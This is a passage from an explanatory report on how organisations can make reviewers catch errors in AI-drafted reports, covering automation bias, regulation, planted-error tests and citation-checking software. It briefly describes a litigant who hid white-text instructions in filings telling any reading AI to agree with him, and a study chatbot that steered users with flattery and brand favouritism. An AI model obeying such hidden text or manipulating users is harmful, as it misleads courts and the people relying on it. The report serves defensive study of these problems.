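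The clause covers only work that the province buys, so it would not have applied to errors that civil servants introduced into the Education Accord. Bidders also disclose only the uses of AI they intend, and a firm may not know when it bids that somebody will use a chatbot to tidy the footnotes a year later, as happened in Deloitte's Australian report. Requiring firms to update the disclosure when they deliver the report, listing the passages and references written or changed with AI, would cover these later uses.

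Even full disclosure only shows the client where to look. In the editing trial by Hazra and colleagues, knowing that an abstract came from AI made little difference to how people edited it. Disclosure might help more if it came with specific duties, such as requiring the client to check a sample of references in any chapter written with AI.

South Africa's communications department and Newfoundland's government have promised internal policies, which would cover the civil servants whom a contract clause leaves out. Newfoundland says that any use of AI within government will be subject to "strict review, human verification, and transparent quality controls". Tromsø already had such a policy, as did the law firms whose lawyers filed invented quotations. A promise of human verification is more likely to make a difference if it names the person who will do the checking and gives them time to do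 it.

Guidance on "meaningful" human review mostly concerns decisions about individuals, such as whether to refuse somebody a loan. European data protection regulators have long advised that a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change an automated decision and must consider all the relevant data, so that the review is more than a token gesture. That is a good standard for reports too. A partner who receives a chapter without its sources can't consider the relevant data, however senior they are. But the guidance doesn't apply to a report just because a model drafted part of it. Britain's AI Playbook for government departments, published in 2025, is broader and includes meaningful human control "at the right stages" among its ten principles, but it leaves departments to decide how to apply this to checking footnotes.

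Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak defence, since Skitka's students knew that their automated aid could fail and most still followed several of its wrong instructions.

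Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for police and border work, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification is important because few of the double checks in the children's hospital were independent.

Most official reports fall outside Article 14 because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit, policing and border control. A system that judges use to research the law can be on the list, but a consultant's drafting tool generally isn't, and a chatbot that an agency like ENISA used to complete its footnotes wouldn't be either.

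Under Article 50 of the Act, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. However, this duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The article doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. An organisation could therefore have a person read a report for sense, sign it off and publish it without telling readers that AI generated it, even if nobody had checked a single source.

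Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these rules makes reviewers check more. If one report in ten contained a false reference and a disclosure clause halved that rate, a researcher relying on published errors alone would need about 430 reports from before the change and 430 from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One Canadian province doesn't commission that many, but governments that adopt similar clauses could pool their reports. A quicker test would be to ask reviewers to record which sources they open, and compare the records from before and after the rule takes effect.

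## Ways of making a reviewer look harder

A reviewer who has been named and given time may still not open the sources. Psychologists have tried to make people check a machine's work more closely by warning them, training them, holding them accountable, or having them form a view before they see the machine's answer. Airport security uses another method, planting fake threats among real bags.

Making reviewers more suspicious can help them catch more errors, but it can also cause more false alarms, in which they reject something correct. In most of the experiments, participants had only their own judgement, so a false alarm usually meant a wrong answer. But a reviewer who wrongly doubts a reference can open the source and see within a few minutes that it is fine. False alarms should therefore do less harm when people check citations and quotations than when they judge whether a recommendation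 is sound.

### Warnings and training

Telling people that AI makes mistakes is easy, but Blanchard and colleagues found weaker and more mixed evidence for general warnings than for any other measure they reviewed. They describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people answered logic questions or estimated numbers with a language model's help. A permanent disclaimer made people less likely to accept wrong answers in at least some versions of the task, but it generally didn't make them better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

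Specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. A law firm could similarly tell its reviewers that a tool often attributes made-up quotations to real cases, so that they would know to search the judgment for the quoted words.

Explaining automation bias to reviewers may also help. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes a further result from the flight simulation in which two-person crews did no better than students working alone. Participants who were told about automation bias and encouraged to verify the aid's output did better than a control group and better than participants who were only prompted to verify.

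Kupfer and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which people chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who had read a warning about possible system errors checked more on some measures and thought they had made better decisions, but they did not choose more suitable applicants. People who checked more did tend to choose more suitable applicants, so the warning may have produced too little extra checking to improve their choices.

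Training can also let people experience a failure. In several experiments that Kupfer and colleagues reviewed, participants practised running a simulated industrial process with an aid that made mistakes. These participants later verified the aid's advice more than people who had not seen it fail. The lawyers in the *Billups* case had attended a course on the ethics of AI, but such a course need not include an exercise in which people miss a false quotation in a draft and then learn of their mistake.

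A warning may also work better when it appears beside the problem than when it comes beforehand. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested this on 150 people planning a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand. Without a warning, people did what the chatbot steered them towards 72% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 54%. A briefing beforehand didn't significantly change what people did or how often they flagged the manipulation.

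One group also had to write a reply to each warning, and its members did not resist significantly better than people who got no warning. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit or harm from replying. The warnings also depended on software that agreed with the script about 80% of the time, so some were misplaced. If the result carries over to reports, a note beside a doubtful footnote should help more than a paragraph in the staff handbook.

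### Making people answer for accuracy

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in a flight simulation in 2000. According to Kupfer and colleagues, automation bias fell when participants were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Holding a partner accountable for delivering a report on time does not make them accountable for its accuracy.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result from an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the experimenters held accountable.

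Accountability had less effect on professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in a modern cockpit, and making them accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots who felt accountable anyway did check the automation more, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

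In the experiment on job applicants, stressing participants' responsibility for the decision did not increase checking either. But they only read that they were responsible, which is a weaker form of accountability than expecting to be questioned.

Pilots already answer for their decisions at work, so an experimenter's instructions may add little accountability, whereas a student in a laboratory starts with almost none. If that explains the difference, making reviewers accountable should help most in organisations like Tromsø municipality, where nobody had final responsibility for quality, and least with lawyers, who already risk court penalties.

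A firm could make accountability more concrete by having a colleague pick three references at random after the review and ask the reviewer to show what each source contains. If the reviewer had skipped half of a 40-item list, the chance that all three picks would be items they had checked is 20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38, or about 12%. The colleague would discover the skipped work about 88% of the time, in perhaps ten minutes. None of these experiments tested such a spot check, but it makes the reviewer answerable for opening the sources as well as for the finished document.

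### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

People who see an answer first tend to adjust it instead of working out their own, an effect called anchoring. Researchers have tried to prevent this with cognitive forcing, an extra step that makes people think before they accept the answer.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people online to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from photographs of meals and choose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In the forcing versions, people had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first, then decide whether to change it.

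| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing methods, such as making people choose an answer first or wait 30 seconds, more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The methods did not differ significantly from one another, so choosing first may work no better than waiting.

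Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that forcing made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that they picked the right ingredient in about 67% of those cases, compared with 72% without forcing. On these rough figures, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. But this calculation counts every mistake equally, and publishing an invented quotation does far more harm than looking up a genuine one.

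People don't always stick to a view they have formed themselves. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rate the likelihood that a defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. An AI's assessment matched the evidence in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third.

In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. The first group then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change it. Only 43% gave the right answer at that stage, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group. Of the 42 people in the first group who were now wrong, ten accepted the AI's verdict and 32 chose "medium". A reviewer who thinks a finding is unsupported could compromise in the same way,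 by adding "may" to the sentence and leaving it in.

People who judged before seeing the AI's assessment did worse when the AI was right. Only 35% of them judged both of the first two cases correctly without help, compared with 63% of those who had already seen the assessment. Agudo and colleagues ran a second experiment with 260 people and clearer evidence. When the evidence pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among those who had already seen the AI's assessment.

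Other attempts at forcing have had mixed results. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people only part of the explanation for a suggestion, so that they had to work out the rest. This reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. In one of the two experiments, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. That task is closer to editing a report than choosing food is, although a spelling mistake is visible on the page. *AI Watchdog* cites a 2026 study of decisions about mental health emergencies in which forcing did not reduce the effect of biased AI advice.

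Participants in the meal experiment also disliked forcing, according to Communications of the ACM, and people who already tended to reason things through benefited most from it. A researcher quoted in the article thinks professionals in medicine or law may tolerate it more readily, which is plausible but not a finding of the experiment.

Before reading the draft, a reviewer can write down what the report should cover, roughly what they expect the main figures to be, and which way they think a trend has gone. This doesn't help with quotations, which a reviewer can't judge as genuine or not before seeing them. But someone who had noted that mainland solar prices had risen since 2018 would have had a reason to question "flat to falling" in the Hawaiʻi electricity report. Since people so easily abandon their first answer, the reviewer should keep the note and look up the source wherever the draft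 differs from it.

### Reading the source first and highlighting

The experiment closest to work on official documents took place at a large multinational company. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had 34 of the company's staff each answer eight questions from employees on topics such as maternity leave and travel expenses. For each question, participants had a real company policy document, averaging about 555 words, and an answer suggested by a language model. In half the tasks, the document did not support the model's answer. Participants could use the answer, edit it or write their own.

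Each participant got one kind of help in half of their tasks. Some wrote their own answer before they saw the model's, and some read the document before they saw the rest of the task. For others, the sentences in the document that most resembled the model's answer were highlighted.

The researchers scored the answers on six yes-or-no questions about quality. Invented suggestions lowered the average score from 5.77 to 4.34, and none of the three kinds of help significantly reduced this drop.

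This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems. Staff used the model's answer in only 13% of tasks where it was invented, compared with 92% where it was accurate, so the methods had little misplaced reliance to prevent. The 34 participants were also split between three methods, so each was probably tested on only about two dozen invented answers, and an experiment that small could easily miss a useful effect.

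The 13% is encouraging. Everyone was told to check the AI's answer against the document, which was on the same screen and took two or three minutes to read. The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, though the two figures aren't directly comparable, because someone can ignore an invented answer without noticing that it is false. Putting a short source beside the draft may help a reviewer more than any instruction to be careful. A consultancy could attach the relevant page of each source to the chapter it sends for review.

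Writing an answer first did not always stop people from adopting the model's errors. One participant wrote that they did not have the information, then saw the model's invented answer about retirement benefits and submitted a version of that instead. Others added a correct answer but kept the model's wrong one. One of them told an employee that they could use the corporate card for a personal hotel booking, and then that they should use their own card. A reviewer makes a similar mistake by adding a sound reference to a false sentence without correcting it.

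The highlighting often marked the wrong passage, and one participant complained it almost never marked the part with the answer. The software looked for text with a similar meaning, which is a poor way to find supporting text. For example, a sentence with the wrong number of weeks of leave closely resembles one with the right number.

Software can instead highlight the words a model is least sure of. Bo and colleagues tested this alongside the disclaimer and found that people accepted fewer wrong answers in some versions, but generally got no better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Blanchard and colleagues report much the same result. Reviewers may also miss errors in text that isn't highlighted because they assume it is safe.

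Reading the source first adds only a few minutes when the source is a page long. Doing this for a report with 45 sources would take days, so a reviewer would have to use the method only for the sources behind the main findings.

### Planting known mistakes

An organisation can test its reviewers by having someone else plant errors in a draft and keep a list of them. The reviewer knows that the organisation does this, but not when or how often, and checks the draft as usual. The person who planted the errors then compares the reviewer's corrections with the list, removes any planted errors that remain, and shows the reviewer what they caught and missed. The reviewer can learn of a missed error the same day, when they might otherwise wait years to hear about one.

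Airports do something similar with software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. Screeners who report it learn from a message that it was a test, and those who let the bag through learn that they missed it. The system keeps the results, so the airport can track each screener's catch rate.

Planted threats also make targets less rare. In laboratory experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. The practice made people more willing to report a target but no better at recognising one, so a higher catch rate would come with more false alarms. Those may be worth accepting in document review, because a reviewer can resolve a false alarm about a reference by opening the source, but the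 experiments did not involve text.

Axon, a US company that makes police body cameras, sells software called Draft One that writes police reports from the cameras' audio. It can insert obvious mistakes, which the officer is supposed to find and remove. This can expose an officer who submits a report without reading it. But an officer can find obvious mistakes by reading for sense, and may still miss a wrong time or a statement that nobody made. There appear to be no published figures on how many of the inserted mistakes officers catch, or on whether the feature helps them find real errors.

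Reviewers may also learn to find only the kind of error that the organisation plants. A reviewer who expects an absurd sentence can skim for it, and one who has seen only planted references to nonexistent papers may search for every title but never open a source. The organisation can reduce this risk by planting mistakes like those that have been published elsewhere, such as a reversed finding, a figure taken from the wrong table or a false quotation from a real judgment.

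A worse risk is that the organisation publishes a planted error. If it plants 20 and the reviewer catches six, somebody has to remove the other 14. Even if each removal has only a 1% chance of going wrong, there is about a 13% chance that at least one planted error will survive. It is safer to plant the errors in a copy, have the reviewer mark that copy, and transfer only the genuine corrections to the original, so that the published file never contains a planted error. This takes extra time, and whoever transfers the corrections can miss one.

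### Estimating how many errors remain

Planted errors can also help an organisation estimate how many real errors a draft contains. Ecologists use the same reasoning to count fish by tagging some, releasing them and seeing what share of a later catch has tags. If a reviewer catches c of the P planted errors, and also finds r real ones, the estimated number of real errors is

r × P / c

Suppose a reviewer catches 6 of 20 planted errors and finds three real ones. The catch rate is 30%, so the three real errors should be about 30% of all the real errors, which gives a total of 3 × 20/6 = 10. About seven are probably still in the draft.

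That estimate is very uncertain. With only 20 planted errors, the reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 52%, which would mean the draft contained about six to 21 real errors. Allowing for luck in how many of the real errors the reviewer found would widen that range. False alarms can also distort the estimate. If one of the three "real" errors turned out to be a sound reference, the estimate would fall from 10 to about seven.

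If a reviewer finds no real errors, the estimated number of real errors is zero, which can be falsely reassuring. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors would miss all the errors in a document containing three about 34% of the time.

The formula also assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. If they aren't, the estimate can be very wrong. In the pilot by Zheng and colleagues, six of 21 people noticed a broken requirement and only one noticed a factual error. If the 21 broken requirements had been the planted errors and the 21 factual errors the real ones, the formula would have estimated 1 × 21/6 = 3.5 real errors, when there were 21.

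Obvious planted mistakes like Axon's would lead to the same kind of underestimate. An organisation would do better to plant several kinds of error and work out a separate catch rate for each. It would need more planted errors in total, but could pool results from several documents to get enough.

An organisation could also use planted errors to compare two ways of reviewing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 50%, it would need about 93 errors for each method, or roughly ten documents with ten errors in each. It would need more if some reviewers were much better than others.

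### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the practices by the strength of the evidence that they make people catch more errors.

| Practice | Evidence | Tried on institutional documents |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the machine's answer | Clear gains in some experiments, but people often abandon their first answer | Yes, with no significant benefit |
| Specific warnings and practice with failures | More checking in several experiments, with less evidence of better decisions | No |
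| Accountability for accuracy | Helped students, but not pilots or people choosing job applicants | No |
| Reading the source first, or highlighting | Little sign of better judgement, though the test of reading first was small | Yes, with no significant benefit |
| Planted errors | Indirect support from visual search | In use for police reports, without published results |
| General warnings | Little or no effect in most tests | Everyone in the company experiment got one, so it had no comparison group |

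Having reviewers decide first ranks only slightly above training them with specific warnings and practice. It ranks higher mainly because experimenters measured whether people gave the right answer when the machine was wrong, whereas several of the training studies measured how much people checked. Warnings and practice may well be more useful for fabricated and misattributed citations, because checking a source usually shows whether the citation is correct.

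Both entries marked "yes" refer to the same experiment, which involved 34 people at one company and used sources about a page long. None of these experiments used a full-length report or a court filing.

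## Checks by software and records of how a document was made

Software can take over some of the checks that busy or trusting reviewers skip, because it compares the last reference in a list with its source as thoroughly as the first. It is good at confirming that a paper or court case exists, but much worse at detecting important omissions in a report.

Liu and colleagues measured part of this range by planting five kinds of error in excerpts from legal briefs. AI agents looked up each citation in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. They also searched the opinions and the web, then listed the errors they found. The table gives the catch rates of three agents, and its last row gives the share of their flags that were correct.

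| Planted error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case that does not exist | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Name and reference from different cases | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% | 19% |
| Quotation with a word or two changed | 95% | 72% | 79% |
| Ruling misdescribed | 83% | 66% | 60% |
| Flags that were correct | 41% | 76% | 17% |

GPT-5 caught the most errors, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. Newer models have replaced all three and would probably do better.

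### Does the reference exist?

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) describes a procedure for lecturers who mark computing dissertations. The lecturer, or a chatbot, looks up each DOI or web address and searches scholarly indexes for the title, allowing for typos and missing subtitles. They flag a reference if its DOI or link leads nowhere or no index has a matching record. *CheckIfExist* (2026) presents a free tool that searches three large indexes within seconds.

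Such checks can be very accurate for academic papers. *GhostCite* applied one to more than 330,000 references that language models had generated, then checked 400 passes and 400 failures by hand. All the passes were correct, and so were 392 of the failures. Of the eight sources the check wrongly failed, four weren't papers, three were poorly indexed and one came from another field.

About half of those references were invented, so a flag was very likely to be right. The figures imply that the check also wrongly flagged about 2% of the real references. In a report with 99 real references and one invented reference, it would flag the invented one and about two real ones.

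*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* describes 326 references in research surveys that needed a second look after an automated check against scholarly indexes. Only 13 were fabricated. Another 79 were items such as blog posts, theses and technical reports, and 19 were real works that the indexes lacked. Official reports would produce more false alarms, because many of their sources are not in these indexes.

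Legal databases have similar gaps. The test by Liu and colleagues included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini flagged 66% of them as false, GPT-5 25% and Claude 11%. The better agents searched other sources before deciding, and GPT-5 confirmed one case by finding a court document that cited it. The perfect scores for nonexistent cases may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers made up those references using series of law reports that don't exist.

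A program can also misread the reference list. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* flagged 939 citations, none of them fabricated, and missed all 13 fabricated ones. It had read the papers as PDFs, where missing spaces joined DOIs to the next word and parts of tables looked like references. It had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. An organisation can avoid many of these errors by checking its draft before converting it to PDF.

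### Do the details match?

A reference can have a real title but false details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 hallucinated references in computing education research, including 17 of this kind. All 17 had at least one false author, so the list of authors is a good place to start checking.

*CiteCheck* (2026) has a language model compare a citation with the closest real record and score the match from 0 to 10. A perfect match gets 10, harmless differences such as "et al." get 8 or 9, and small errors such as a year off by one get 6 or 7. Fixed cut-offs then turn the score into a verdict. An organisation using this method could set a stricter cut-off for statutes than for background reading.

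Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. Thirty-three of the references had problems such as wrong titles, mismatched authors or faulty DOIs.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

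Someone who followed up every RefChecker flag would look at 68 references instead of 104 and miss one problem. The tool is useful for reducing the work of checking by hand, but it is far from replacing it. The sample was also small, and one document contained 26 of the 33 problems.

Some fabricated references contain enough real details to pass these checks. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* calls them chimeric, and nine of the 13 fabrications in its audit were of this type. One cited a real 2023 paper called Self-Refine with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title, but the preprint number was correct, so anyone who looked it up would find a real paper. The audit's automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, largely because the altered titles often no longer led to the real work. A person had to read the entries to identify the rest.

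Page numbers are difficult to check because they are often available only in paid databases. In the legal test, about a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

### Does the quotation appear in the source?

A program can check a quotation without AI if it has the text of the source. It takes the words between the quotation marks, ignores differences in spacing and capital letters, and searches the source for the same sequence. If the quotation contains an ellipsis or square brackets, the program searches for the parts on either side. When it finds no match, it can show the reviewer the closest passage.

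An exact text search is better suited to checking quotations than a language model, which may accept a misquotation because the meaning is right. In one misquotation that Liu and colleagues planted, "falls within" became "resides within". GPT-5 caught 95% of such changes, but the weakest model caught only 31%. An exact search would catch all of them if it had a clean copy of every source.

Scanned documents cause false alarms, as do small differences in style such as "fact checking" and "factchecking". But some of the unexpected flags are real mistakes. The agents found more than ten that lawyers had made in the original briefs, which all predate ChatGPT. One lawyer quoted "jurisdiction over all" where the source had "jurisdiction of all".

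Exact matching also helps with figures. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested ways of tracing numbers in papers by AI research agents to the entries they came from. A program with fixed rules looked for matching terms, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged the same claims. When both accepted a claim, they were right 51 times out of 52, but they agreed on only about half of the claims that could be traced. When only Claude accepted a claim, it was right 80% of the time. The paper recommends letting the program clear the claims it can and using the model to sort the rest for a person. A number may be correct even if neither can trace it.

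### Does the source support the claim?

Language models are good at checking whether a source supports a claim when they are given the source's text. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court, with short claims about each. The models had to classify each claim as supported by the decision, contradicted by it or neither. Accuracy over 3,396 claims ranged from 81% to 97%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, may have had an advantage, because the researchers had used it to prepare the examples on which they based the claims.

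The models were better at detecting contradictions than missing support. On average, they accepted 4% of the claims that contradicted the decision and 15% of those that the decision didn't cover. The worst model accepted almost half of the claims that weren't covered.

The models sometimes used legal knowledge that wasn't in the source to judge whether a claim was supported. One claim described a case as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision gave only the number of the traffic law. Most of the models marked the claim as supported. A lawyer might not object, since the description fits the law. But models that check claims this way would also accept a well-known fact cited to a paper that never mentions it.

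Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, since there were only eight claims that all seven got wrong. A simple majority vote wouldn't have helped, because at least four models were wrong on 158 claims, whereas the best model alone was wrong on about 100.

Checking is harder when the software has to find the sources. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 used up its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, although half of the excerpts had no more than two citations. The longest brief in their collection had over 1,000 citations. Most of that searching would be unnecessary if the drafter attached the sources.

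A document can also contain instructions meant for the model that checks it. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes a Connecticut case in which a litigant hid white text on a white background in his filings, telling any AI that read them to agree with him. The court wasn't using AI to decide the filing, so the trick failed. An organisation that has a model check outside documents should remove hidden text first.

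### Is anything important missing?

Williams argues that reviewing a draft cannot reveal missing content "even in principle", because nothing on the page points to it, and that somebody has to redo the work. One New York judge has called AI-assisted filings that ignore binding appeal decisions a major problem.

Language models have a similar difficulty even when they have the complete source. In an August 2026 study, Fox and colleagues gave models transcripts of medical consultations and asked them to judge the clinical notes. The researchers had removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, keeping a correct version of each for comparison. They tried eight designs, varying whether the model had to consider completeness as well as accuracy, whether it gave a score or a yes-or-no verdict, and whether it answered once or eight times.

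The eight designs rated the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered facts, counting ties as half. When facts were missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In practice, there is no correct version to compare a note with. The design that ranked pairs best flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 6.5% of the complete ones. With yes-or-no verdicts, the same design flagged 42.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 32.1% of the complete ones.

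The researchers tried five families of remedy:

- asking about completeness as well as accuracy
- changing the form of the answer
- asking eight times instead of once
- rewording the instructions
- having an optimisation program rewrite the instructions

None of these attempts made detection usable. Under the study's definition, a usable detector had to flag flawed notes clearly more often than complete ones, and flag no more than 10% of the complete ones. Telling one judge explicitly to report missing facts raised its catch rate from 13.1% to 25.6%, but it still flagged 12.1% of complete notes. The optimisation program seemed to improve the instructions, but the improvement disappeared on new notes.

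Fox and colleagues concluded that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to look for. They had more success when software first listed the facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and then checked whether the note contained each one. The software flagged any note that lacked a critical fact and identified what was missing. It flagged 24.6% of the flawed notes and 2.7% of the complete ones. When the model was given the same procedure in a single set of instructions, with more room to reason, it flagged 36.9% of the flawed notes and 6.2% of the complete ones, at a cost of about five cents a note.

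Even so, most of the flawed notes went undetected. Both methods nearly always failed when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when someone had removed an examination finding but the diagnosis still referred to it.

Listing the facts redoes part of the work, as Williams says a reviewer must. It is possible here because the transcript contains everything the note should record. A summary of interviews or consultation responses has a similar source, so software could list the points people made and look for each one in the summary, but a literature review has no such complete source.

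For some documents, an organisation can write its own list of requirements. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on three kinds of document, such as a letter to a landlord. For each kind, the model received the requirements and five flawed texts. It had to generate questions for the writer about whatever was missing, and its questions covered every gap in 14 of the 15 texts. It also generated questions about details that were not required, despite instructions not to. These were short texts, but a model could check a report against the client's instructions in the same way.

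### How to find repeated text

A program can find text that recurs across many documents, like the paragraph in Ofsted's report cards, by comparing short sequences of words. It splits each document into overlapping sequences of, say, three words, and discards duplicates. For each pair of documents, it then calculates

overlap = sequences in both documents / distinct sequences in either document

The result is 0 if the documents share no sequence and 1 if their sequences are identical. Take two invented sentences:

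- Leaders should keep up their work in all areas.
- Leaders should keep up their work in reading and mathematics.

The first has nine words and so seven three-word sequences, from "leaders should keep" to "in all areas". The second has ten words and eight sequences. They share five, the last of which is "their work in". There are 7 + 8 − 5 = 10 distinct sequences, so the overlap is 5/10, or 0.5.

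Longer sequences produce fewer chance matches. Two identical 71-word paragraphs share all 67 of their five-word sequences, an overlap of 1. If someone changes one word in the middle of one copy, such as a school's name, five sequences in each version no longer match the other. The two versions still share 62 of 72 distinct sequences, an overlap of 0.86. A program that flagged pairs above 0.8 would catch both the identical pair and the edited one.

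Comparing whole documents can hide a repeated paragraph. Two 1,000-word reports that share only a 71-word paragraph would have an overlap of about 0.03, so the program should compare paragraphs instead. A computer can easily compare all 5,253 pairs in a set of 103 reports, which would be impractical for a person.

Most false alarms come from wording that should be the same, such as legal definitions and descriptions of method. The organisation can keep a list of approved standard text and have the program ignore it. The program also misses paraphrases, so it would not detect that a language model had given every school the same advice in different words.

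### Whether software makes reviewers complacent

When the software passes every reference, a reviewer may assume that the citations are sound, even though the software has checked only that the sources exist. The reviewer could then miss false quotations and misattributed citations, much as the students in Skitka's experiment missed events that their automated aid did not flag. No published experiment appears to have compared how people review a report with and without such a checker, so the size of the effect is unknown.

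The software could still be worth using. Suppose a draft has ten errors, four of them invented references, and a reviewer working alone would catch three of the ten. If a checker catches all four invented references and the reviewer then stops looking, six errors remain instead of seven. But if only two of the ten are invented references, eight errors remain, which is worse than having no checker. Drafting tools that search the web make the second case more likely.

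Reviewers could do their own check before seeing the software's results, and the software could list what it hasn't checked. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* recommends that tools distinguish "not found" from "not checked" and report their evidence instead of a pass or fail. To test whether these measures work, researchers could plant errors that the software can't detect and compare how many of those errors reviewers catch with and without the software.

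### Records of the checking

Even a careful check fails if the organisation issues a different version of the document. Hopkins, who has worked in British policing and investigations, describes a Florida case, *JMOR Properties v. Artist Alley Townhomes*. A lawyer told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI-generated draft and prepared a corrected version, but the court received the uncorrected draft.

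Hopkins recommends tying approval to a specific version. One way is to have software calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, even a comma. The person who signs off records the code, and whoever releases the document checks that the file still produces the same one. If it doesn't, software can show which passages changed, and the approver needs to review only those. This would be useful for late formatting work, like Deloitte's use of AI to complete its citations. But people who have to approve every corrected typo may start approving changes without looking.

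In a second record, the drafter lists each factual statement with its source, the page or paragraph, and the exact words that support it. A reviewer or a program can then go straight to the passage. A language model could fill in this list and invent the supporting words, so a program should check that those words appear in the source.

An organisation can also keep a log of which sources each reviewer opened, and when. The log would show which sources nobody had opened, which is still unknown for Deloitte's original review. It can't show that anyone read the sources, because a reviewer could click through 45 links in two minutes.

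People may object to being monitored or worry about who will see the logs. According to Williams, New York's courts keep the prompts that judges and court staff give to AI tools as records subject to audit and disclosure. At least one court in the state has given a litigant's prompts conditional protection as material prepared for trial.

Systems should create these records automatically, because a name or signature is easy to fake. Hopkins describes AI-generated court transcripts in *Arbuckle v. Tanner* that carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had not produced them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and contacted the transcriber.

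### The case for measuring error rates

Records like these can show that people followed a procedure, but not that the procedure catches errors. In July 2026, Williams argued that the legal system relies on policies, training and review because it lacks evidence about how often AI tools fail. He cited a New York judge who concluded that draft histories, metadata and prompt logs are the only kind of evidence now available to courts.

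Williams proposes that computing researchers and lawyers divide legal work into small tasks, agree on reference answers, and measure how often each tool fails at each task. Law firms and legal aid groups would get software to run the same tests on their own confidential documents. Testers would report the task, jurisdiction, document type and tool version with every result, and repeat the measurements when the tool or the law changed.

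Testing an AI tool on sample briefs could help a lawyer decide which parts of its work to check, though it would not reveal what is missing from a particular brief. If the tool left out a binding precedent in one of every ten test briefs, the lawyer would have good reason to repeat the search for precedents, however convincing the draft was.

This has a precedent in litigation. For over a decade, courts have accepted software that sorts documents for disclosure, because people can label a sample and measure how many relevant documents the software misses. Williams acknowledges that generated text is harder to test, because lawyers may disagree about the right answer and producing one can take as much work as writing the document. His proposal is a list of requirements and research problems, and nobody has yet built the full system.

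The proposal does include some records, such as the tool version, prompt and data, so that a court can reconstruct what happened. It also includes measures of how people use the tools, such as the share of drafts that reviewers accept unchanged. Williams warns that a high share could mean either that the tool is reliable or that the reviewers are lenient. A log of the sources the reviewers opened would help to distinguish between the two.
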